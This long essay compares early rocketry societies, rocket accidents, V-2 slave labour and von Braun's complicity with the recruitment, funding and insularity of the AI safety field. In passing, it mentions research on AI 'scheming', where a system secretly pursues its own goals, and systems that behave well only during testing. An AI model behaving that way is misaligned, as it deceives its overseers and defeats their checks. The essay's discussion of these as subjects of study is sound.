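Many of the people who later worked in rocketry started out as readers of books about space travel. Rocket engineering was not yet a profession in the 1920s, so they had to find one another, raise money and find somewhere to work before any employer wanted them. AI safety also began with people reading essays and fiction online. By 2026 the field offered training, salaries and well over a billion dollars a year in grants, so joining it took much less conviction than before.

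### From Jules Verne to a Moscow lecture hall

Jules Verne was an early influence on rocket pioneers in several countries, including Tsiolkovsky, Malina and, according to Siddiqi, Goddard. But Verne had a vast number of readers, and very few of them built a rocket. We know what the engineers read as boys because people later asked them, while nobody asked the readers who went into other work. Fiction seems to have made people want to reach space without showing them how to work towards it.

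In Russia, Iakov Perelman's popular science books explained the physics of spaceflight to people who could not follow Tsiolkovsky's papers. Korolev and Glushko both read them, and Glushko was writing to Tsiolkovsky by age fifteen.

In April 1924 about a dozen students at the Zhukovskii air force academy in Moscow, excited by newspaper articles on space travel, formed a rocket section. According to *Making Spaceflight Modern* (Siddiqi, 2007), which draws on the group's own papers, the students asked Tsiolkovsky to come and lead them. He was delighted, but he was in poor health and would not leave Kaluga, so he sent two copies of his science-fiction novel instead.

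The section then put up posters for a public lecture on 30 May by Mikhail Lapirov-Skoblo, an engineer and official who had written about spaceflight in *Pravda*. Tickets sold out two days before the lecture, and the museum hosting it had to call the police to control the crowd. The students had brought books by Perelman and H. G. Wells to sell, and these sold out within minutes. The evening raised 2,500 rubles, a huge sum at the time. Afterwards the students invited the audience to join a larger society, and 179 people signed a list.

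The archives preserve 121 of those names, the same number that Winter analysed. All but 17 of these people were men, and about 60% of the total were in their twenties. There were almost as many workers as students. One member, Valentin Chernov, could not choose between music and space travel, so he studied astronomy and played the violin part-time at the Bolshoi Theatre.

The false news about Goddard's Moon rocket helped fill the hall. Perelman had given the launch date as 4 July. Goddard was partly responsible for the rumours, because he had recently repeated his claim that a rocket could reach the Moon. His biographer David Clary, whom Siddiqi cites, calls him a "publicity hound" who hoped that attention would bring in money. As late as 1926, another group of Moscow amateurs prepared a list of questions for Goddard, apparently believing that he was coming to debate his Moon rocket.

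The new society could attract people but had little for them to do. Tsander presented a detailed plan for a laboratory in July, but there is no sign that the members ever set it up. They also planned a monthly journal, *Raketa* (The Rocket). Tsiolkovsky offered an article, Tsander and others wrote theirs, and a member drew a cover with a rocket flying over a planet. No publisher would take the journal, and the society could not afford to print it alone. A newspaper refused to run a free notice that the society had books for sale.

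The society's members had different aims. Grigorii Kramarov, the revolutionary who chaired it, recalled forty years later that nobody had expected to send people into space soon. He and his colleagues hoped to help build socialism by bringing science to the masses. When one organiser proposed lectures on specialised topics, the others voted for talks with general appeal. The society was gone within the year, and Siddiqi attributes its loss of momentum to the state's indifference.

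### The VfR's journal and its shrinking membership

The VfR published a journal, which the Moscow society had been unable to do. Johannes Winkler, the VfR's first president, edited *Die Rakete* (also "The Rocket") from 1927 until the end of 1929, and it reached people who lived too far from Breslau to attend meetings. Membership reached 870 while the journal was running but had fallen below 300 by 1932. Because the journal closed just as the Depression began, it is hard to tell which drove members away.

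The VfR did almost all of its rocket work from 1930 on, while it was shrinking. Subscribers far away had helped fund the society and spread its ideas, but the rocket work needed a few people who could come every day. Mass unemployment made such people easier to find. Rudolf Nebel let unemployed craftsmen live at the site in return for work on the rockets.

The American and British societies relied on print even more. The American Interplanetary Society published a bulletin from 1930, which it later renamed *Astronautics*. The British Interplanetary Society, whose members could not legally fire rockets, published a journal from 1934.

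### Working without pay

Tsander is an extreme example of a believer who worked without a salary. He took a job at a rubber factory in 1915, apparently because he thought rubber might insulate spaceships. In June 1922 he left a job at an aircraft engine factory to design a spaceplane full-time. His former workmates collected donations among themselves to feed him. They were very fond of him, but Siddiqi doubts that they shared his belief in space travel. Tsander thanked them with a talk on how old people would stay healthy more easily in space and how Martian inventions might make everyone happy.

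Frank Malina's group at Caltech worked for three years without pay. Two of its main members, Parsons and Forman, had no university post, but Malina took them on because he was interested in the same problem. Von Kármán approved their programme but "had no money in the lab to give us", Malina recalled in *Frank J. Malina Interviewed by Mary Terrall* (1978). Malina supported himself by working on the wind tunnel, drawing the illustrations for von Kármán's textbook and studying wind erosion for the Soil Conservation Service. Parsons and Forman would go into the Mojave Desert to make explosives for money. The group's largest private gift came from another young man at Caltech, Weld Arnold, who promised $1,000. Otherwise the members used their own pocket money.

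Malina also had to resist good career advice. In 1936 Clark Millikan, a senior member of the laboratory, told him to drop his planned doctorate on rockets and go into the aircraft industry, but von Kármán overruled Millikan. When Malina took a question about his thesis to Fritz Zwicky, who taught him mechanics, Zwicky shouted that Malina was a fool because rockets could not work in space, though he became a consultant to the project about two years later.

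Conviction started the group but did not keep it together. By 1938 Apollo Smith had gone to work for Douglas Aircraft, von Kármán had drawn another member, Hsue-shen Tsien, into other research, and Parsons and Forman had drifted away. Malina was "holding the 'fort'" alone and becoming discouraged. Then the Army Air Corps became interested in rockets for aircraft. After Malina reported to a committee in Washington, the National Academy of Sciences paid the group about $1,000 to study the literature and write a proposal. The group asked the government for $100,000 and got $10,000, which was enough to bring people back.

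Tsander and Malina both depended on people who did not share their hopes. Tsander relied on his workmates, while Malina relied on von Kármán, whose main interests were turbulence and supersonic flow, and on the meteorologist Irving Krick, who wanted a rocket that could carry weather instruments higher than a balloon could. Belief could keep someone working for a few years while others helped with food, a room or a signature, but it could not support a research programme for a decade.

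### Goddard's money and secrecy

Goddard had more money than any of these groups but far fewer colleagues. In 1930 the Guggenheim family, which had also paid for Caltech's aeronautical laboratory, began funding him to build and test rockets near Roswell, New Mexico, initially with about $25,000 a year. He worked there with his wife and a handful of mechanics. When Malina visited him in 1936, Goddard was friendly but would not discuss the details of his engines.

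Goddard did engage with other space enthusiasts. In 1924 he wrote to the Moscow society that he would be interested in cooperating with it, and sent it an article on the speed needed to reach the Moon. He later corresponded with the amateurs who put on a space exhibition in Moscow in 1927. Siddiqi describes him as obsessed with proving that he had been first. His public claims about what rockets would do recruited people thousands of miles away, but he kept his methods to himself, so other engineers had to rediscover much of what he had learned.

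Goddard was probably held back by a lack of colleagues rather than by secrecy. His highest flight reached only about 2.7 kilometres, while the Caltech group's WAC Corporal climbed 71 kilometres in 1945, after nine years of work that had begun with almost nothing. This is not strong evidence that an open community beats a well-funded loner, because by then the Caltech group had army money on a scale that Goddard never had. The German army's programme was at least as secret as Goddard's, and it built the V-2. It had hired von Braun from the enthusiasts, and it employed enough specialists to check and extend each other's work. In the 1920s, joining an amateur society was one of the few ways to get colleagues.

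### How readers became AI safety researchers

Fiction drew people into AI safety too. Many prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's essays and his long fan-fiction novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* helped them decide to join the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Unlike Verne, Yudkowsky wrote for a forum where readers could reply to him, and some soon began working on the problems he described.

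Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, published the study of this process in 2024 that Ahmed had earlier described as research in progress. They began with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the online debates and takes a job at an AI company, where she keeps reading the same forums in her spare time. By an "epistemic community" they meant a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and they studied what newcomers and members do in four places:

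- *career advice and web forums*, where newcomers learn which problems matter and meet people who work on them;
- *forecasting*, above all of when very capable AI will arrive;
- *research papers*, which circulate on the forums as well as at conferences;
- *prize competitions*, which pay people for ideas and bring in new ones.

Ahmed and her colleagues argued that these activities reinforce each other, and that the community keeps its influence because its members spread into companies, universities and government. Their study describes the field around 2022 and 2023. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave the field large sums through his FTX Future Fund, which closed within a year when his company went bankrupt. Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, so their study can't show whether AI safety is more closed than fields such as AI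 ethics or particle physics.

Interviews give a better idea of why people joined AI safety before it was a sensible career. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) draws on interviews with effective altruists and researchers in California and England. One graduate student at first rejected the arguments for AI safety because they clashed with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how much future people's lives should count. A computer science professor stayed out of the field because he expected to lose his funding and be unable to support his students. "Maybe if I were a better person", he said, he would spend more time on it.

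Like Malina, the student put a moral or personal conviction ahead of the advice his profession would have given him. The professor's answer is a reminder that people who have to fund students could hardly do the same, so an unfunded field will tend to recruit people who are young and unattached.

### The field's size and its entrants in 2025 and 2026

About 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in 2025, up from roughly 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and the like. These are rough estimates from organisations' websites, and they leave out many researchers at universities and in China. The VfR's peak membership of 870 isn't directly comparable, because most members only paid a subscription.

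The best-known route into AI safety research is MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. Its largest cohort had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, some from Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (MATS, *Summer 2026*). About 2,200 people applied, according to an analysis of the selection process (MATS, 2026), so roughly one in eighteen got a place. For its next winter programme, MATS offers fellows a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing, and free housing and meals.

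The programme also gives newcomers contacts and a reputation. In a survey of 123 former fellows, 32 said MATS improved their research or technical skills, 30 that it strengthened their CV, 24 that it gave them professional connections and 21 that a mentor wrote them a reference. People who had done well were probably more likely to reply. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field.

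Other grants help people change careers. BlueDot Impact, which began by running courses, had made 1,276 grants totaling $9.15 million by November 2026, almost all of them that year. Someone leaving another job to work on AI safety or biosecurity can ask it for up to $200,000, and decisions take twelve days on average.

Figures on entrants' backgrounds are patchier. *From Paperclips to Bombs* reports a survey of LessWrong members in which 56.5% worked in computing and 67.1% were atheists. Taillandier and colleagues summarise surveys from around 2019 in which effective altruists were mostly white, male and between 25 and 34, and more than 90% had a degree. Both groups only partly overlap with the AI safety field, where many people have since dropped the effective altruist label. Recruiters now seek people from a wider range of backgrounds. MATS (2026) says it welcomes researchers with no experience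 of machine learning, and policy professionals with backgrounds in national security or US–China relations, though this does not show whom it admits.

A newcomer may now apply to work on AI safety because the work is interesting, well paid and good for a career. A place at MATS in 2026 is therefore much weaker evidence of someone's beliefs than Malina's work on rockets was in 1936.

### Who pays for AI safety

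The dominant funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until recently, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

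Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares the main funders using estimated figures. Its 2025 total for Coefficient Giving includes a fund for other catastrophic risks, which raises the total.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
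| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders together | about $32 million | about $138 million |

On these numbers, Coefficient Giving's share falls from about 72% to about 54%, though some grants pass through two funders and so are counted twice. The other money is also less independent than this fall suggests. Moskovitz is funding $29 million of the $63 million in grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and the investor Jaan Tallinn is funding the rest. The two men are also the largest named backers of Lightcone Commons, one of the smaller funders. The biggest new source, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large stake in OpenAI, whose models safety researchers study.

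Few people decide where AI safety funding goes. A recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says that philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on the field within several years but depend on a tiny number of advisers. It says a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. A job advertisement may overstate the job's importance, but the staff numbers in Manifund's bulletin also suggest that few people make these decisions.

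### Recruitment to effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism began in 2022 among pseudonymous Twitter accounts and spread mainly through social media. Supporters joined by adding "e/acc" to their profile names. The most prominent account, "Beff Jezos", belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and founded the computer-chip start-up Extropic. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which made a similar case to a much larger audience.

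Nobody needs a grant or a fellowship to act on these beliefs. A supporter can start or join an AI company, which investors will fund if they expect a profit. This makes the movement's size and effect very hard to measure. Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants would probably not exist without someone's concern about the risks, but investors would put money into AI even if nobody had written a manifesto. Adding the movement's four-letter label to a profile is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a salary, so it is weak evidence of commitment.

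### The dispute over insularity

Critics argue that AI safety has become too closed. Its researchers, funders and company staff often share offices and houses in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, and many are friends or partners. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who worry about studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. Most of these studies come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected dangerous AI, and the critics fear that these authors will read too much into ambiguous behaviour. They compare the work with research in the 1970s that overstated apes' ability to use language.

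Closed circles can also waste effort. Academics who study language models complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of interpretability research, keep rediscovering published methods. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave unflattering reasons for the topic's popularity: students need advisers, "there is free pizza," and funders need people to give grants to.

The field's defenders say they had to build their own institutions because universities would not do the work. Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy, declined in 2011 to recommend a grant to Yudkowsky's institute, partly because few experts endorsed it. By 2015 he had concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and Open Philanthropy began to fund AI safety. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says most academics regarded the subject as "very fringe" until quite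 recently. Saphra compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

This is a good defence of how the field began but a weaker defence of staying closed, because universities have changed their minds. Between 2019 and 2026, the share of AI safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known safety organisation or funder behind them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 that could be checked had such a connection. Even if the check missed many connections, most of the recent growth seems to have come from outside the original community. These counts leave out forum posts, though, so they may make the field look more open than it is. Funding is still concentrated. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the safety papers, and the next most common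 philanthropic funder appears in ten.

The other main defence is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo, says that even the fastest conferences take three months to publish a paper, and that three months in AI is like three years elsewhere. People who know each other can skip much of the vetting. In August 2023 four people, including an Anthropic researcher and a director of MATS, gave $143,000 through Manifund to start a research group called Timaeus. Timaeus later merged into an organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). Manifund was raising money when it gave this example, and naturally picked a success. The larger grant also came from within the same network, so it doesn't establish that the research was sound, only that other insiders rated it highly.

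Someone who expects dangerous AI within two years can reasonably skip a three-month review, but with twenty years, there is time to check whether the results hold up. The AI safety community's own forecasts therefore help justify its habit of not waiting for outsiders, who might have questioned those forecasts.

Dependence on one funder could also discourage criticism, though this is hard to test because nobody can count the articles that people decided not to write. Transformer published its critical article even though Coefficient Giving is its main funder, a fact disclosed in the article, and this is a small piece of evidence against the worry. Employers can discourage criticism too. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through researchers' papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing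 to start.

### Research norms as a remedy

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight duties for the field. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, report failures, disclose funding and conflicts of interest, and keep an up-to-date list of what they don't know. For any major safety claim, they would also have to commission at least one independent team to try to break the result. Navaie argues that safety research has to show that something will not happen, even with a system that might behave well only during testing, and that a good average score is poor evidence for this.

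Navaie checked ten published papers on AI alignment. Nine seriously discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its main claim. With only ten papers, the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28%, and Navaie scored them alone. Navaie did not check ordinary machine-learning papers for comparison, and describes them as rarely replicated too. The results therefore suggest that alignment research lacks outside verification, but not that insularity is the reason.

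The code would address some of the critics' complaints better than others. A hostile replication could catch a researcher who had read too much into a model's behaviour, provided that the second team did not share the first team's assumptions. If both teams had trained at MATS and were funded by Coefficient Giving, disclosing this would not make them independent. Replication also takes time, which many researchers think they lack. Navaie would apply the strictest rules only to the claims that matter most, and admits that a laboratory adopting the code alone would fall behind its rivals. Journals and funders could solve that problem by requiring the code of everyone. More than half of the field's grants come from one organisation, which could impose much of the code by itself.

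## The dangers believers accepted and the harm they allowed

Navaie's code would catch mistaken results, but a community that builds things can also get people killed. The rocket enthusiasts risked their own lives, and some later helped to run a weapons programme in which thousands of prisoners died. In both cases, belief in a great future explains less than it seems to, although one might suppose that such believers would accept almost any danger or harm to reach it.

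### Rocket accidents

Max Valier, who had made his name with rocket cars, was short of money for years and often interrupted his research to earn lecture fees. In the spring of 1930 he persuaded the industrialist Paul Heylandt to give him a laboratory and assistants, but no salary, for work on liquid-fuel engines, according to Flying Cars and Food Pills' *Max Valier*. On the evening of 17 May he was running an engine on a test bench with Heylandt's engineer Walter Riedel. They were turning the valves by hand to raise the chamber pressure, and the engine exploded just as the pressure reached 7 atmospheres. Riedel caught Valier as he fell and went to look for a car, leaving a machinist, Arthur Rudolph, to look after him. When Riedel came back ten minutes later, Valier was dead. A tiny splinter had hit the main artery near his lungs. He was 35, as the Evening Post's *Max Valier Dead* (1930)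 reported in New Zealand two days later.

In 1930, rocket engineers normally stood next to their engines because they had to adjust them by hand. Popular Science's *Max Valier* says the engineers of that decade survived mainly by luck. According to NASA, Oberth's assistant Klaus Riedel lit a motor that summer by throwing a burning, petrol-soaked rag over it and ducking before Oberth opened the fuel valves.

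The GALCIT group in Pasadena was more careful, at least at first. It held its first engine test in October 1936 in the Arroyo Seco, a dry gulch outside the city. Agle (2011), in *The spark of a new era*, writes that the members chose the place because they were unlikely to kill anyone there other than themselves. Most sheltered behind sandbags, and a few behind a rubbish dump. Three attempts to light the engine failed. On the fourth, it fired for about three seconds before the oxygen hose broke loose and snaked across the ground spouting flame, and everyone fled.

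Malina recalled in an interview that the group's most dangerous moments came when it experimented on campus (Malina and Terrall, 1978, *Frank J. Malina*). The members hung a small motor from a fifty-foot pendulum inside the aeronautics building. It misfired, a corrosive cloud of nitrogen tetroxide drifted through the building, and the group had to leave the next day. The group then built an apparatus on a platform outside, and in about 1939 the apparatus blew up. Malina had just left to deliver a typewriter to von Kármán's house. When he came back, he found that a piece of a pressure gauge had flown through the spot where his head had been and lodged in a piece of wood. Parsons and Forman were shaken but unhurt. People on campus began to call the group the "suicide squad", and it eventually moved its tests back to the Arroyo.

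Where the group worked depended largely on money. Malina (1969) explained that the Air Corps' first $10,000 was too little for permanent facilities, so the group had to choose between the campus, where it was not very popular, and temporary equipment in the riverbed. It did not get six acres beside the Arroyo until 1940.

Devotion put some of these men beside the engines, since nobody was paying Valier or, at first, Malina to be there. But it is hard to show that believers ran any given test more recklessly than other people would have. Riedel and Rudolph took the same risk as Valier as part of their ordinary jobs. The German army hired Kurt Wahmke, a chemist and physicist who had been a teacher, to study liquid-fuel propulsion. He died in an explosion at its Kummersdorf proving ground in 1934, according to aviatik.info. Money did not remove the danger either. Nitric acid and petrol wrecked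 a test stand belonging to the US Navy's rocket group. In the summer of 1944, when Malina's laboratory had a large army contract, 60 pounds of hydrogen peroxide exploded there in a steel tank, and nobody established why. New propellants were dangerous to everyone who handled them, and belief mainly determined who was willing to do so unpaid. Parsons, who survived all the group's accidents, died years later while making explosives for a living.

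Most of these men had chosen the risk, unlike the people who breathed the gas in the aeronautics building. Homer Boushey, the pilot who tested JATO in 1941, was in between. A week before his flight, a ground test had thrown rocket parts in all directions, but Boushey, a former student of von Kármán's, agreed to fly.

### Camp labour at Mittelbau-Dora

The prisoners who built the V-2 had no such choice. The missile first flew successfully in October 1942. Hitler soon approved production, although the design was immature and the war in the east had taken most of the available workers. Rudolph, the machinist who had looked after Valier, was by then the chief production engineer. In a memo of 12 April 1943, he recommended using prisoners from SS concentration camps, as he had seen an aircraft factory do. The first prisoners reached Peenemünde on 17 June, according to the University of Alabama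 in Huntsville's *Engineers*.

British bombers hit Peenemünde that August, and Hitler ordered production to move underground. On 28 August the SS brought 107 prisoners from the Buchenwald camp to a fuel store in a mountain near Nordhausen, in central Germany. They and thousands who followed had to turn its tunnels into a factory, the Mittelwerk. Their camp, Dora, later became the centre of a larger camp system, Mittelbau-Dora.

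For months most of the prisoners lived inside the mountain. They slept in bunks four levels high beside tunnels where blasting went on day and night. They had too little water and used oil barrels as toilets. The SS registered five deaths in September 1943 and 669 in January 1944, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp*. The SS also sent away three transports of a thousand ill and dying people each, which brought the real toll to nearly 6,000 by the beginning of April.

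Conditions improved for a time once the prisoners moved into barracks and missile production began. Between 5,000 and 6,000 prisoners worked on the missiles in twelve-hour shifts, alongside 2,000 to 3,000 German civilians. In June 1944 the company had to forbid the civilians from beating the prisoners or stabbing them "with sharp instruments". The SS hanged prisoners for sabotage, often with little proof, and in March 1945 it hanged 57 Soviet prisoners in one day.

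About 60,000 people passed through the Mittelbau camps, and at least 20,000 of them died, by the conservative estimate in the Mittelbau-Dora Memorial's *History of the concentration camp*. SS files record about 12,000 of these deaths, but they omit the dying people whom the SS sent to other camps and those who died on the death marches of April 1945. The memorial's *The Numbers of the Dead* puts the victims of the marches and evacuation trains alone at about 10,000, and concludes that a total of 20,000 is almost certainly too low.

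Many of the prisoners were digging tunnels for aircraft factories, so the V-2 was not responsible for all of these deaths. Neufeld (2020), in *"Wonder Weapons" and Slave Labor*, attributes at least 10,000 to the missile. That is about twice the number of people killed in its attacks. Prisoners also worked at other V-2 sites, where nobody has counted the dead. Neufeld thinks up to 10,000 more could have died there.

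### What von Braun knew and did

Von Braun joined the Nazi Party in 1937 after being asked to by letter. He became an SS officer in 1940, after Dornberger advised him that refusing would be awkward for the missile programme. In *Wernher von Braun and the Nazis*, Neufeld judges that von Braun had little interest in Nazi ideology but no convictions that would have made him refuse, and that he could probably have found an excuse not to join.

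Von Braun had no part in the first decisions to use camp labour, but on 25 August 1943 he chaired a staff meeting that recommended using prisoners to produce the missile underground. Hitler had apparently settled the matter already, so the meeting may have changed nothing, but it means he had accepted the plan before the first prisoners entered the tunnels. He visited the Mittelwerk about a dozen times. In 1969 he told a West German court that he had seen terrible conditions there. He never admitted seeing dead bodies or receiving the sabotage reports that led to hangings.

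The most incriminating document is a letter von Braun wrote on 15 August 1944 to Albin Sawatzki, who ran the technical side of the factory. Sawatzki had suggested using prisoners with technical training to build test equipment. Von Braun replied that he had "immediately acted" on the idea by going to Buchenwald to look for suitable prisoners and arranging their transfer with the commandant. Most of the letter is about finding a large enough workshop. Near the end, he asks for privileges, such as civilian clothes, for a French physicist he wanted to lead the group, so that the man would be more willing to work independently.

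Stuhlinger and Neufeld (2003), in *Wernher von Braun and Concentration Camp Labor*, disagreed about what this letter shows. Ernst Stuhlinger, a physicist who worked under von Braun in both Germany and America, remembered him saying in 1944 that he was angry about the treatment of the French physicist, Charles Sadron. According to Stuhlinger, von Braun planned to move the whole group to Peenemünde, where it would be safer. Sadron gave this view some support in 1947, when he wrote that von Braun had been almost generous to him and had tried several times to help him, even after Sadron bluntly refused the job.

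Neufeld accepted that Sadron's memoir was the best evidence in von Braun's favour, but pointed out that the letter mentions only a workshop in the tunnels, and that von Braun could not have freed anyone from the SS by moving them. Stuhlinger was also recalling events from nearly sixty years before, and he was von Braun's friend and had co-written an admiring biography of him. Even if Stuhlinger remembered correctly, von Braun had gone to a concentration camp to obtain workers. Kindness to one prisoner may lessen his guilt, but it doesn't change what he did for the programme. Neufeld could not prove that the transfer took place, though he thinks it probably did.

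By 1944, von Braun had less freedom to object than he'd had in 1940. The Gestapo had arrested him that March, and anyone at Peenemünde who spoke openly about the tunnels risked becoming a prisoner. Fear can explain his silence, but Neufeld says in Air & Space's *How Much Did Wernher von Braun Know, and When Did He Know It?* that he kept working "day and night" with total commitment, even after his arrest, which fear doesn't explain. Von Braun expressed some remorse about the prisoners in letters from the 1960s and 1970s, according to Smithsonian magazine.

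### How the story changed after the war

In April and May 1945, American newspapers and newsreels showed the dead at Nordhausen, and some reports connected them with the V-2. Within two years the connection had almost vanished from public view. Neufeld traced how this happened in a chapter of *Remembering the Space Age*, edited by Dick (2008). The US Army wanted German engineers for its own missiles, so it classified their Nazi records, including von Braun's SS rank. Dornberger's memoir, published in German in 1952, left out camp labour. Von Braun mentioned the underground factory but blamed its cruelty on the SS general in charge of construction. In 1947 an American military court acquitted the factory's general director, because the trial dealt only with the mistreatment of individual prisoners.

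Space travel let popular accounts recast the engineers as apolitical dreamers who had put up with the army because it had the money. In 1963 an East German author published evidence of von Braun's SS membership in a book that sold or circulated nearly half a million copies in the Eastern bloc, but Western readers paid little attention. Von Braun's American obituaries in 1977 did not mention his SS rank or the Mittelwerk factory, according to PBS's *Wernher von Braun's Legacy*. The engineers' wartime past reached a wide American public in 1984, when Rudolph, who had become an American citizen and helped to build the Moon rocket, gave up his citizenship rather than contest a case over his role in the factory.

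The engineers' own post-war accounts are therefore weak evidence that the dream of space guided what they did in the war.

### Whether the dream of space explains the complicity

Belief in spaceflight may not explain why engineers accepted slave labour, since there is no sign that those without the belief were less willing to accept it. Neufeld points out that most of the roughly 120 specialists who followed von Braun to America had joined the programme under the Nazis and had no earlier connection with rockets or spaceflight. They worked beside the same prisoners. Other industries used the practice too. Rudolph copied it from an aircraft factory, and by 1944 Germany was using seven million foreign workers, almost all of them forced. Neufeld concludes that every German weapon made after 1942 was produced with some forced or slave labour.

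In *Engineering Consent*, Petersen (2005) argues that professional ambition, military pressure, fear and the culture of the base together shaped how specialists at Peenemünde behaved. Only a fraction of them were committed Nazis. The rest came to see their work as essential to a nation fighting for survival, and other people's suffering as much less important. Unlike the dream of space, this explanation covers the whole workforce. The process Petersen describes also resembles what happens in a belief community, except that the shared conviction was about the missile and the war.

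Unlike von Braun, Frank Malina left weapons work, though he shared the same dream. He had helped build rockets for the military during the war because he thought the Nazis had to be defeated. Afterwards he sat in meetings in Washington "planning the next war", and would break into cold sweats. He hated the idea of using the rockets to bombard people. At the end of 1946, against the wishes of Caltech and the military, he took leave to work for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. A general telephoned shortly before he sailed to try to change his mind, but Malina left and never went back.

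Malina also left because he was tired, disliked running a large laboratory and wanted to see the world. He still kept his shares in Aerojet, a military supplier. The other remaining founders sold theirs in the early 1950s, and the price then rose by roughly 300%. Malina's shares made him financially independent, and in 1953 he became a full-time artist. He had long thought that a person with independent means was "much freer to do what he wants".

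His case shows that wanting to reach space doesn't force anyone to keep building weapons. We can't tell from it what he would have done in von Braun's position, because he resigned in peacetime, in a country that did not arrest people for talking about spaceships.

Belief probably mattered most at the beginning. In a memoir he drafted in 1950, von Braun wrote of his group's first dealings with the army in 1932, "We felt no moral scruples about the possible future use of our brainchild." He said they cared only about how to get the most money for exploring space. This was before Hitler took power and more than a decade before Dora. The version published in 1956 left out the sentence about scruples. His dream of spaceflight gave him a reason to accept the army's offer without asking what the army wanted. Ambition, nationalism and fear are enough to explain why he and his colleagues stayed.

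### The argument for building AI first

Nothing in American AI development is comparable to Mittelbau-Dora. The V-2 programme served a dictatorship in a war of conquest, worked prisoners to death and produced a weapon for terrorising cities. Staff at AI companies can resign, speak to journalists and go to court, and their products have mostly civilian uses. The people who ran the Mittelwerk could see the prisoners dying, whereas the catastrophe AI safety researchers fear is a forecast. Only von Braun's reasoning at the start of the military detour carries over to AI. He thought the army was going to pay for rockets and that he might as well build them.

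Several leading AI companies began with a similar thought. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly not stop developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped to found OpenAI that year. In 2021 former OpenAI staff who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic, which has called its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous a "calculated bet". The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

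1. Powerful AI is coming, whatever any one company does.
2. The world will be safer if careful developers are at the front.
3. Careful developers should therefore build it.

Critics of the claim that AI is coming anyway reply that people have held back other technologies. Katja Grace, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), includes human cloning and nuclear power among her examples. Defenders answer that cloning a person offered little profit or military advantage, while AI offers both, and that several American and Chinese companies would carry on if one stopped. This is a strong argument that powerful AI will arrive, but it is weaker on the timing. Neufeld estimates that the V-2 may have changed when large rockets arrived by as much as a decade. If safety researchers need time, a company that makes powerful AI arrive two years sooner has done harm, even if it would have arrived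 anyway.

The usual argument for having careful developers at the forefront is that they can study the most capable systems, show that precautions are practical and be taken seriously by governments. Other companies sometimes follow their example. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable ones within eight months, though governments were also pressing for them. The objection is that competition makes developers less careful. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each team chooses how much to slow down for safety, and the first to finish wins. Adding another team can raise the chance of disaster, because every team then has more reason to neglect safety.

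Simple arithmetic shows what the disagreement is about. Suppose that a careful company has a probability p of finishing first, that the risk of catastrophe is r_c if it does and r_o if someone else does, and that its entry adds a risk d by making everyone hurry. Without the company the risk is r_o. With it, the risk is p·r_c + (1 − p)·r_o + d. Entering therefore makes the world safer only if

p(r_o − r_c) > d

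If the company has a 30% chance of winning and would halve a 20% risk, the left side is 3 percentage points. A race that adds more than 3 points of risk would outweigh that benefit. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If rivals copy the company's precautions, d could be negative. But good intentions affect only r_c, and a careful company with little chance of winning has to justify itself by its influence on the others.

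Founders are also poor judges of their own carefulness. The founders of each of these companies thought they would handle AI more responsibly than whoever was ahead, and they can't all have been right. Letting outsiders inspect the systems and publish what they find would partly address this problem.

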